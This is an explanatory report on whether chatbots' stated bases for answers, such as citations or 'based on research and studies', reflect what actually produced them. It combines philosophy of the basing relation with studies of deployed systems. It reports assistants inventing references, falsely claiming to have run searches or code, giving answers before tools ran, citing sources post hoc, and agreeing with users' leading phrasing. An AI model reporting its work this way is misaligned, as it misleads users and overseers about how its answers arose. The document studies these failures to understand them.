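# Whether a chatbot's stated basis for an answer is its real basis

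## What "based on research and studies" says, and how a chatbot arrives at an answer

Chatbots often tell users what an answer is based on. For example, if a user asks whether zinc shortens a cold, a chatbot might reply that it does, "based on research and studies". The quoted words are a *stated basis*, which is anything a chatbot gives as the grounds for its answer, whether research, a named source, a reason, or an action such as a search. A stated basis is a claim about how the answer came about, separate from the claim about zinc. It is *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the answer, and *plausible* if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

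Nothing looks wrong with the reply about zinc, and the studies exist. *Zinc for the prevention and treatment of the common cold*, a review from Cochrane, which pools medical trials, covers 34 studies, 19 of them on treatment. It concludes from eight studies of how long colds last, with 972 participants, that zinc may shorten a cold by about two days. "Based on research and studies" ordinarily means that the research influenced the answer, though a charitable reader could take it to mean only that such research exists, which is true. A doctor who guessed right without ever having opened a zinc trial would mislead a patient by using the phrase. Whether the phrase is true of a chatbot in the ordinary sense depends on how the chatbot arrived at its answer.

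### From training text to an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a base model that approximates the distribution of language in its training text. Roughly, the model has learned which strings of words are likely.

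Few developers disclose what that text contains. The Allen Institute for AI does, for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 76.1% come from web pages and 13.6% from some 84 million academic documents. The training data for such a model may well include the zinc trials, and presumably also includes the pharmacy blogs and forum threads. In a later training stage, the Olmo team added 5.9 billion tokens of question-and-answer pairs from a set called Reddit To Flashcards. The team also removed URL references from the academic documents when preparing them. Training adjusts the model's weights but leaves no index of the documents that shaped them.

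A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can produce from its weights alone, with no document in front of it. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with fetching a stored entry from a database, since the model reconstructs the knowledge through computation as it answers. The model therefore has no record marked "zinc, two days, Cochrane" to look up.

The model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes in the *context*, which is the text that the user and the system have supplied plus whatever the model has already written, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the step again. For an answer with the tokens w1 to wn to a question q, this gives:

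P(w1 … wn | q) = P(w1 | q) × P(w2 | q, w1) × … × P(wn | q, w1 … wn−1)

The model produces the words "based on research and studies" by the same multiplication as the word "yes". The procedure doesn't require the model to inspect where "yes" came from before it writes the phrase. In the zinc exchange, the phrase comes after "yes", so "yes" is already in the context when the model writes it.

Writing word by word doesn't make a chatbot's stated basis true, but it doesn't make it false either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study of the internal workings of its Claude models, found that Claude chose a rhyme word before writing the line that led up to it. Kalai's group also point out that human speakers produce one word at a time.

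*Post-training* turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the base model further on selected examples, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human ratings or, in subjects like mathematics, from an automatic check of the result. Neither kind of reward has to depend on how the model arrived at its answer. A rater who reads "based on research and studies" can judge whether the reply sounds right, but cannot see what produced it. Kalai and colleagues add that most benchmarks give a point for a correct guess and nothing for "I don't know", so optimising for those benchmarks trains the model to guess.

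### Documents, tools and written reasoning

A bare model has only its weights and the user's question. The products people use are larger: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other software. One common addition is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system fetches documents, puts them in the context and asks the model to answer from them, usually with citations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the difference as two formulas, here in lighter notation:

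From the weights alone: P(a | q)

With retrieval: P_RAG(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | q, d) × P_ret(d | q)

Here a is the answer, d is a document, and P_ret(d | q) is the probability that the search returns d. The sum runs over all documents in the collection.

The second formula is usually used to explain how retrieval helps, but it also shows how retrieval can have no effect. Suppose the model would answer "yes" with the same probability whichever document it received, and with no document at all. Then P(a | q, d) equals P(a | q) for every d, so it factors out of the sum. The retrieval probabilities add up to one, which leaves P_RAG(a | q) equal to P(a | q). The system can therefore find and display a review that made no difference to its answer.

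Tools work in a similar way. The model writes a request for a search or a calculation, other software carries it out, and the result goes into the context.

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Ettinger and colleagues used one base model to make both Olmo 3 Think, which writes such a trace, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it. A system without a trace answered "sugar cube". A system with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The trace becomes part of the context, so it can change the answer that follows. It is harder to know whether it did so in a particular case, because a model may write steps that don't affect its conclusion.

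### Four routes to the same sentence

At least four processes could have produced the reply about zinc.

The model may have recalled the answer. Its training data included many texts that link zinc to shorter colds, so its weights now make "yes" a likely continuation. Even recall can involve intermediate steps rather than just repeating a text. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step representing "Texas" before the answer "Austin". When they replaced Texas with California in that step, the answer became "Sacramento".

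A right answer also doesn't prove that the model remembers a source. Ye and colleagues gave OLMo 2 models multiple-choice questions about events that took place after the models' release. They first removed every question that any of the models had ever answered correctly without the options. The largest model still chose correctly about 44% of the time, compared with 80% or more on material from its training text. Answer options make guessing easier, but the model had no study, report or article about these events to remember.

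Alternatively, the system may retrieve the Cochrane review and the model may take its answer from there, which is probably what most users imagine. However, a model may not use a document it is given, and studies differ on how much models rely on supplied text. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore the supplied text, which can conflict with what they learned in training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) cites work in which models tend to favour the supplied text over their own memory. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the tasks. In follow-up work that Augenstein describes, conflicts between document and memory often led models to rely on the document when they checked claims. On common-sense questions, where such conflicts were fewer, models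 relied more often on memory. For zinc, the review probably agrees with what the model learned in training, so a "yes" doesn't show which of the two the model used.

The user may have supplied the answer. Suppose the question had been "Zinc shortens colds, doesn't it?" *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives a reason to expect a model to agree: human raters prefer responses that agree with them, and post-training on human feedback optimises for what raters reward. Anthropic's researchers saw similar behaviour when they gave Claude a hard mathematics problem and an incorrect hint. Claude sometimes worked backwards, finding intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. A chatbot that agreed about zinc in this way would be right only because the user happened to be right.

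Finally, the model may have worked the answer out in a reasoning trace. It might write that several trials tested lozenges, that their results varied, and that the pooled estimate favours zinc, then conclude "yes". The information it reasons from still has to come from the weights or the context, so this route overlaps with recall and reading, and real answers presumably mix all of them.

A reader cannot tell from the wording which process produced the answer. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) found no link or bracketed citation in the text of 99.7% of responses from Perplexity, which searches the web, and 99.9% of those from GPT-5.2. For Google's Gemini, the share was 97.5% with search and 99.2% without. Systems that search keep their sources in a separate data field, and their prose looks much like that of other systems. The study could still identify which of three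 searching systems wrote a single response more than 99% of the time, but recognising a system's style does not show whether a particular answer came from a web page or from the model's weights. Brand questions are also a narrow sample, and the percentages may differ for health questions.

### Five kinds of stated basis

Chatbots do not always speak as vaguely as in the zinc exchange. The same answer could carry any of these:

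- **Unnamed research:** "based on research and studies".
- **A named reference:** "according to a Cochrane review".
- **A citation of a retrieved document:** a link, after the sentence about zinc, to a page that the system fetched.
- **A reason:** "because zinc stops the virus from multiplying".
- **A reported action:** "I checked the recent trials".

When a chatbot says its answer is "based on research and studies" without naming any, the reader has no source to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) classes such language as a "verification signifier", meaning words that suggest authority without showing any evidence, and reports that it appeared far more often than links in logged conversations.

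A reader can look up a named reference, and sometimes it is wrong or invented. Kalai and his co-authors asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. Biswas and Lin cite *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a United States federal court sanctioned attorneys who had submitted fictitious legal authorities from an AI system. Even when a reference is real, its existence shows only that the model could produce the name.

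When a chatbot cites a document it retrieved, the page exists, but the chatbot may have included the link because someone asked for one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that 97.8% of GPT-5's responses included at least one URL, after the researchers had told the chatbots to cite any sources they consulted. The paper treats such figures as partly a measure of compliance with that instruction.

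Reasons are harder to check, because a good reason can still be the wrong account of what happened. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead described carrying the one, which is a correct way to add and is how people explain addition in the texts Claude learned from.

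Claims about actions, such as having run a search, are different because they can often be checked against a record outside the model. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found assistants that claimed to have visited a link, or presented invented output as the result of running code. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) scanned responses for claims that a machine had run a computation. The scan flagged 26 responses, and two experts confirmed ten as fabricated. The scan matched only wording, so ten is a minimum and a poor measure of how often this happens.

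*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) shows one way a chatbot's stated basis can differ from its real one. In 462 of 469 runs where proprietary models made no successful tool call, the model wrote its tool request and its final answer together. The surrounding software detected the final answer and stopped before running the tool, so the answer gave the result the model expected. The software was partly responsible for the missing tool calls, since Qwen2.5-14B called its tools in 61% of runs in this set-up and in 93.5% through a different interface.

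### True, supported, produced

Whatever its kind, a stated basis invites three questions, and it is easy to answer one of them while thinking one has answered another.

1. Is the answer true?
2. Does the source support the answer?
3. Did the source produce the answer?

Whether zinc shortens colds is an unsettled medical question. Cochrane estimates that it shortens them by 2.37 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 4.21, and the reviewers rate the evidence as low-certainty. *Shortcomings in the Cochrane review on zinc for the common cold (2024)* argues that a percentage would fit the data better than a number of days, because a one-day cold can't be shortened by 2.37 days. A flat "yes" would overstate the review's finding. But we could settle this dispute without learning anything about the chatbot.

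*CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) describes attribution as the cited evidence supporting every claim in a response. A reader can test this by comparing each claim with its cited source, and a citation that passes is a *correct citation*. Support depends only on these two texts, so here too the reader doesn't need to know how the model works.

The subject here is whether the source produced the answer, which the other two questions do not settle. Suppose the model would have written "yes" from its weights in any case, and added the Cochrane review to fit. The answer is roughly true and the review roughly supports it, but the review did not influence the answer. Such a citation is *post-rationalised*. A source can also produce an answer it does not support, as when a model retrieves a page claiming that zinc *prevents* colds, misreads it, and replies that zinc shortens them.

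It matters what produced an answer, even when the answer is true and the source supports it, because the reader wants to know what the chatbot would have said if the research had come out differently. If the "yes" came from the review, a review that found no benefit should have changed it. But the chatbot might well have given the same answer, and still called it "based on research and studies," if the "yes" came from old web pages or the user's hopeful phrasing.

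## What would make the claim true

When a chatbot says it based an answer on some studies, it claims that a particular relation holds between the studies and the answer. Philosophers call this the *basing relation* and have long argued about it in people. It holds between a reason and a belief if the person holds the belief for that reason, according to *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

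A person can have a good reason for a belief and still not hold the belief for that reason. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, uses this fact to separate justified beliefs from merely justifiable ones. Suppose a doctor believes zinc works because a fortune cookie said so. She later reads a sound trial that could justify her belief, but she still holds it because of the cookie. Similarly, a chatbot can have a sound review in its context and answer "yes" because of something else. We can draw this distinction without settling whether chatbots have beliefs.

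What does it take for a reason to be the basis of a belief? Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, outlines four answers:

- **Causal:** the reason causes the belief.
- **Dispositional:** the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason.
- **Doxastic:** the reason seems to the person to be a good one.
- **Defence:** the reason is what the person would offer if asked.

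The defence account can't be used to check a chatbot, because whatever the chatbot offered would count as its basis. The doxastic account has a similar weakness, since a model could rate the Cochrane review as excellent evidence without having used it. The causal and dispositional accounts let us test whether the stated basis is the real one. Causal theories are the dominant kind, according to *Epistemic Reasons II*, a guide to the philosophical literature.

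The AI researchers Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw much the same distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may give legal weight to considerations that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell wouldn't need the explanation.

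*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates two meanings of "attribution". A *corroborative* attribution names a source that supports the answer. A *contributive* attribution names a training source that mattered to how the model produced it. In the paper's example, a model answers that the moon is 3,475 kilometres across. Any page that gives this figure corroborates the answer, whichever model gave it and whether or not that model trained on the page. To find out whether a page contributed, we would have to compare the model with one trained on everything except that page. If the second model said only "at least 3,000 kilometers", the page contributed. The same comparison works for a document in the context and takes much less computation, because it requires no retraining.

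### The answer must depend on the source

"I based this on the Cochrane review" requires, to begin with, that the answer depend on the review. Had the review found something else, the chatbot would have answered differently. Let d be the published review, and let d′ be a copy altered so that it finds no benefit from zinc. The answer "yes" to the question q depends on the review's findings if:

P(yes | q, d) > P(yes | q, d′)

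The gap between the two probabilities shows how strongly the answer depends on the findings. One answer to each version is weak evidence of a gap, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable*. If the model said "yes" in 95 of 100 runs with the published review and in 20 of 100 with the altered one, the findings would matter a great deal. If the counts were 95 and 93, they would hardly matter. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise recommend grading faithfulness by degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and every method would fail an all-or-nothing standard.

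The altered copy should differ from the original only in its findings. An example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps show why. A man sees Sylvia, becomes rattled, spills tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief, but the belief isn't based on seeing her. A retrieved document can also affect an answer without being its basis. For example, a model might answer more boldly whenever the context contains something medical, whatever the text concludes. Removing the review would then change the answer, but changing only its findings would not, because the model never used them.

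*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that says so. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document, which makes the citation faithful, or from its training, which makes it post-rationalised.

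Wallat and colleagues' definition is stricter than the one used here, because it also requires the cited page to support the answer. If a chatbot names the page it used but has misread it, as in the earlier example about preventing colds, it reports its process correctly, but they would still call the citation unfaithful. It seems better to treat support separately, because the chatbot in this example misread the page but correctly reported using it.

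### The report must depend on the use

Now suppose a developer instructs a chatbot to end every answer with "based on the documents I retrieved". Any answer from any chatbot falls into one of four cells:

| | The chatbot claims the source | The chatbot does not claim it |
|---|---|---|
| **The source produced the answer** | True claim | Unreported use |
| **The source did not produce the answer** | False claim | Correct silence |

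This chatbot's answers always fall under "claims the source". If retrieved documents produced 80 of its 100 answers, it makes 80 true claims and 20 false ones. That may look like a decent record. But if we move the chatbot to a subject where documents produce only 10 answers in 100, the same phrase will be true 10 times in 100. Nothing about the phrase has changed. The probability that the chatbot used a source, given that it claims to have done so, is:

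P(used | claimed) = P(claimed | used) × P(used) / P(claimed)

If a chatbot always makes the claim, P(claimed | used) and P(claimed) are both 1. P(used | claimed) therefore equals P(used), so the claim doesn't help a reader judge whether the chatbot used the stated basis.

Each of the 80 claims is still true, but only by luck, just as someone who forecasts rain every day is right on wet days. To be useful to a reader, the claim must also *track* the use of the source, meaning that the chatbot would not have named the source had it not used it. A simple measure of tracking is P(claimed | used) − P(claimed | not used), which is 1 for a chatbot that claims a source exactly when it has used one, and 0 for a chatbot that always or never claims one. To estimate it, researchers need answers with and without the claim. If they examine only answers with citations, they can count false claims but can't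 find unreported use.

### Nothing decisive may be left out

A claim can meet both requirements and still mislead. Suppose a user asks, "Zinc shortens colds, doesn't it?", and the chatbot replies, "Yes, according to a Cochrane review." Suppose also that the review made a real difference to the answer and the chatbot would not have named it otherwise, but that the chatbot would have replied "perhaps, though the evidence is weak" to a neutrally worded question. The user will conclude that the review led to the flat "yes", when the answer also depended on the hopeful phrasing.

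The stated basis should also include every decisive factor. A factor is decisive if changing it alone would have changed the answer. Taken literally, this is too demanding, because the answer depends on billions of weights, which no sentence could list. A workable version covers only the decisive factors that a reader would not take for granted. Readers already know that a model's training matters, for example, but they don't expect the answer to depend on the word "doesn't" in the prompt. Careful researchers could disagree about which factors readers take for granted.

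Citations can also miss the main point of an answer. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has citations on the word "novel" and on the book's title, which was already in the question, but none on "three months", which is what the user asked for.

### When memory and document agree

In the zinc case, the model's memory of zinc and the review in its context may each be enough to make it say "yes". Philosophers call it *overdetermination* when two causes are each enough to produce the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a table that has four legs at the corners and one in the centre. Either the corner legs or the centre leg alone could hold the table up. If two reasons were each enough for a belief in this way, the belief would be based on both.

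Simple counterfactual tests have trouble with such cases. Here is what they would find if the original answer was "yes":

| What produced "yes" | After removing the review | After reversing its findings |
|---|---|---|
| The review alone | The answer changes | The answer changes |
| The review and memory, each sufficient | Still "yes" | Depends on which prevails |
| Memory alone | Still "yes" | Still "yes" |

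If we remove the review and the model still says "yes", we can't tell whether the review played a part in the original answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that an unchanged answer can count as evidence of an unfaithful explanation, but that inference would be a mistake if the review and something else were each enough to produce the answer. Wallat and colleagues say that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it in another way, such as from memory. An unchanged answer is therefore compatible with a faithful citation.

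Reversing the review's findings works better, at least for a model that lets documents override its memory. But it also creates a conflict that the original case lacked, and earlier research found that conflicts can change how much models rely on documents. A model might ignore a review that agrees with its memory but use one that disagrees. A changed answer would then show only that the review *could* have determined the original answer, not that it did.

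Another approach is to set the chatbot's memory aside. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Kevin McCain's theory that, roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y once we ignore any redundant causes. Researchers can't easily delete what a deployed chatbot has learned about zinc, but they can ask it about invented or very recent matters, where its weights are little help. If it answers correctly from a document, the document was enough by itself.

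This still doesn't show that the model used the document when memory was available. It may have answered from memory alone and turned to the document only when memory was taken away. To find out, we would have to look inside the model as it answers, which later experiments in this report attempt.

Some philosophers would count certain reasons as bases for a belief even though those reasons did not cause it. In an example by Keith Lehrer that is central to the debate, a superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the client's innocence. He sees that the reasoning is good, but his emotions about the case are so strong that only his faith in the cards can make him believe the conclusion. Lehrer thinks the reasoning still gives the lawyer knowledge. Marshall Swain accommodates this view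 by counting a reason as a basis if, roughly, it would have caused the belief had the actual causes been absent. Alvin Goldman finds the example unconvincing.

I agree with Goldman, at least about chatbots. If a lawyer told the court that the reasoning had persuaded him when it hadn't, his report would be false, however good the reasoning was. A chatbot makes the same mistake when it cites a review that played no part in its answer. If the review and memory both contributed to the answer, "I based this on the review" is true but incomplete.

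Reversing the findings shows directly what the chatbot would have said if the research had come out differently, even when the test can't show what produced the original answer.

### Three ways to say it

With these requirements in hand, we can compare three things a chatbot might say after telling a user that zinc shortens colds:

| Wording | What has to be the case |
|---|---|
| "Studies support this." | Studies exist that support the answer. |
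| "I recall this from training and have not looked it up." | The answer came from the weights, and the system ran no search. |
| "I based this on these studies." | The answer depended on the named studies. |

"Studies support this" is a corroborative claim, so it would be just as true if the chatbot had guessed the answer. "Support" might be too strong a verb, because the evidence on zinc is of low certainty.

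"I recall this from training and have not looked it up" makes two claims about how the chatbot produced its answer. A log of the system's actions will show whether it ran a search. It is harder to check whether the chatbot recalled the answer, because an answer produced without a search may have come from the user's phrasing or from a guess. As we saw, OLMo 2 models often chose the right option in questions about events that happened after their training. Even so, this wording is useful in practice because it avoids citing a source the chatbot may not have used.

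"I based this on these studies" is the most demanding of the three. If the system retrieved the studies, we can test the claim by altering them. If it retrieved nothing, the model may still have learned about zinc from those studies in training. People often forget where they learned something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of believing that tigers are native to Asia. Some philosophers hold that such a belief can still be based on the forgotten reason that first caused it. By analogy, a model might base its answer on a trial that it read in training and can no longer identify.

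But this would not entitle the chatbot to name particular studies as its basis. The finding about zinc presumably also appeared in news stories and on pharmacy blogs. A model retrained without the trials might still say "yes" because of the blogs, and a model retrained without any one blog would still have the trials and the other blogs. The answer is again overdetermined, this time by many more sources. The chatbot could more safely say, "Texts I was trained on link zinc to shorter colds."

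### Is an explanation just more text?

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that even a well-built chatbot can't report its basis correctly, contrary to what I have assumed so far. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts the explanation one token at a time, without examining the process that led to the output. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. He thinks asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no difference.

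One of the New York lawyers who filed invented cases tried to verify them by asking ChatGPT. It replied that they were real and that he could find them in legal databases.

I think Sarkar is right that the explanation is more generated text, but this alone doesn't show that the explanation is false or ungrounded. "Zinc may shorten colds" is generated text too, and it can be true and can come from a document. The argument also needs the premise that the model has no access to information about how it produced the answer. Sarkar states this step as a conditional: *if* that information is not accessible, the explanation can't reflect it. The claim therefore depends on whether the model has that access.

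A chatbot's explanation of its answer may draw on more than the words of the conversation. Chatbots generally use a network design called the transformer, which computes internal values at every position in the context. When the model writes a later word, it can use the values at earlier positions as well as the words themselves. If it answers "yes" and then says the answer is "based on research and studies", some of what it computed to produce the "yes" is still available when it writes the explanation. If the user asks for the explanation in a later message, the same model can recompute those values from the conversation. A different model given the same conversation would compute different values.

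This reply shows that faithful explanations are possible, but not that models give them. Claude had its earlier computations available when it explained how it added 36 and 59, and it still wrongly described carrying the one. Sarkar also cites studies in which models failed to explain their outputs accurately, and that evidence holds even if his theoretical argument fails. Experiments are needed to find out whether models draw on their stored values when they explain themselves.

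Sarkar makes an exception for links to web pages, such as those in Microsoft Copilot. He counts them as true explanations because they rely on mechanisms and authorities separate from the model. A separate mechanism may well guarantee that a page exists. But if the model decides which page to cite for each sentence, the citation is also generated text, and the page may not have influenced the answer.

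### A causal link from state to report

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, offer a more useful criterion. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. A chatbot that is right about itself only by luck does not meet this criterion.

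Comșa and Shanahan apply the criterion to two cases. In one, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. Gemini's account included the claim that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done. They conclude that the account most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

The other case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Gemini 1.0 Pro was asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes and "love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The causal link is clear because the temperature affected the sentence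 on which the model based its judgement. These are chosen examples, and the model didn't always get it right.

Anyone could have made the same judgement by reading the sentence. Comșa and Shanahan count this kind of inference as introspection because their criterion doesn't require special access. For some stated bases, this inference is enough. A chatbot meets the criterion if it says "I have not looked this up" because it finds no documents in its context. But if the context contains both the Cochrane review and the answer "yes", rereading it can't show whether the "yes" came from the review or from memory, because the words are the same either way. To tell the two apart reliably, a chatbot would need a link to something beyond the text.

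### The human parallel

People also misreport their reasons. Comșa and Shanahan cite authors who doubt that we have immediate access to our own minds, including the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (*Telling more than we can know*, 1977). On such accounts, we work out our own reasons much as we work out other people's, for example by finding a rationale for something we have just done. A man who says he chose a restaurant for its food may be giving the explanation he would give for anyone else's choice.

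People don't know their own reasons perfectly, so we shouldn't demand that chatbots do. But human error doesn't show how often chatbots go wrong, or why. A model has learned from many human explanations, so it can produce the same words as a person through a quite different process. People also form lasting memories of what they do, so a doctor can often remember whether she opened a journal. A chatbot depends on its context for a record of its searches, and if that record is missing, it may be unable to tell whether it searched.

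### Useful instead of faithful?

Since faithfulness is so hard to establish, perhaps we should ask for useful explanations instead. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that self-explanations are highly plausible and questionably faithful, but could still be highly *actionable*, meaning that they help people make better decisions. For example, a medical chatbot could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who would assess the explanation as an argument rather than as an account of how the model reached a conclusion.

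They call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a replacement for it, and say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This fits poorly with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments. A doctor who can check every step of a good argument can act on it wherever it came from. Similarly, a reader who gets a fair summary of the zinc trials and checks it against the review has what he needs to decide about lozenges.

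A reader who can't check the argument, or doesn't have time to, has to rely on the chatbot's judgement. It then matters whether that judgement depended on the evidence or on how he phrased his question, and a test of usefulness won't necessarily show which.

Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can be useful without reflecting how a system reached its answer. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users make better decisions with this system because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached those answers. Similarly, a chatbot that said "based on research and studies" only when it was right would be very useful, even if no study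 had ever influenced what it said.

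## Observing deployed chatbots: claimed sources and what stands behind them

The simplest way to study what chatbots say their answers are based on is to collect answers that real users received and look for the claimed sources. This doesn't require access to a model's weights. But a conversation contains only what the chatbot wrote, which may reveal little about how it produced the answer.

### Many appeals to research, few links

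Biswas and Lin used logged conversations from two public collections. From ShareChat, which contains conversations that people shared publicly, they took those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who opted in. Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 pairs. In 368,644 of these, the chatbot made a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and the user responded to it. The percentages below refer to these 368,644 pairs unless stated otherwise.

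Biswas and Lin looked for appeals to outside authority by matching each answer against a fixed list of word patterns, which would catch phrases like "research suggests". The patterns matched 31.9% of answers. Only 1.33% contained a written-out web address, or 1.46% when formatted links and any source records saved by the platforms were also counted.

The correlation between mentioning research and including a link was only 0.03, which implies that roughly 2 in 100 answers that mentioned research included a link, compared with about 1 in 100 of the others.

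Both figures need some correction. A human coder checked about 20 of the answers that the patterns had flagged for appeals to authority and agreed with about two thirds of the flags. If that rate held for all the flagged answers, the share of answers invoking authority would fall from 31.9% to about 21%, still 16 times the rate of web addresses. Twenty answers are too few for a precise estimate, and Biswas and Lin give a range of 14% to 27%. The true share could also be higher, because nobody counted the appeals that the patterns missed.

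The link figure is harder to interpret. Web addresses appeared in only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers, although Perplexity is a search product that shows its sources to users. The study of brand recommendations found that such systems keep their sources in a separate data field, not in the prose. The released records include that field for Perplexity and something similar for Grok, but no direct equivalent for ChatGPT or Gemini. A ChatGPT user may therefore have seen links that are missing from the records.

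Perplexity's records include saved sources. Biswas and Lin searched its answers with a stricter set of patterns, designed to catch language that resembles a citation, and found such language in 10.3% of them. About 60% of those answers had a saved source, and the rest had none. The 24-to-1 ratio between appeals to authority and web addresses is based only on the text of the answers, so it probably exaggerates how often users had nothing to open.

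Biswas and Lin did not test whether the answers were accurate or whether the linked pages supported them. Their patterns matched only wording, so the figures can't show how often "research suggests" was a false claim about an answer's origin.

### Asking for the references

A researcher who wants something more definite to check can ask the chatbot to name its sources. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), an audit in BMJ Open, did this with five chatbots in February 2025: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Each chatbot answered ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance). Two experts per subject rated the answers, counting an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. According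 to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic.

The researchers also asked the chatbots for ten scientific references at a time. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, reports in ScienceAlert that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. The median completeness score was 40%. The errors included wrong authors and broken links as well as invented papers, so the score doesn't mean that 60% of the papers were invented.

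These errors differ in what they show about the stated basis. A paper that doesn't exist can't have influenced an answer, so a chatbot that names one as its basis is wrong, and a library search is enough to prove it. A wrong author is much weaker evidence, since the model could have learned from a real trial and then attached the wrong name to it. A broken link may point to a page that used to exist.

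The audit probably overstates how often ordinary users get bad answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which may have inflated the error rates. Eickhoff adds that the researchers tested free versions from early 2025. But he thinks the conditions were fairly realistic, because most people use the free versions and don't word their health questions carefully.

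Newer chatbots still make up references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* measured the share of references that each chatbot made up when answering questions about rosacea, a skin condition. The share ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so a comparison of fabrication rates alone would leave out most of its answers.

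By contrast, *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no invented links or studies. The chatbots in that study linked to bodies such as the World Health Organization and to papers in journals such as the *BMJ*, although some links to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention no longer worked. The subject may explain part of the difference, because large public bodies publish prominent pages about this vaccine, whereas a request for ten papers on stem cells calls for much more obscure sources. The BMJ Open researchers also asked for a fixed number of references, which may have led chatbots to invent some when they could not produce enough real ones.

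If a chatbot had passed the test by listing ten real papers, all with the right authors, that would have shown that it could name the papers, but not that it had used them.

### Do readers look?

Invented references would do less harm if readers looked them up, but Eickhoff doubts that readers do, because a neat reference list looks like proof and gives a lay reader little reason to question the text above it.

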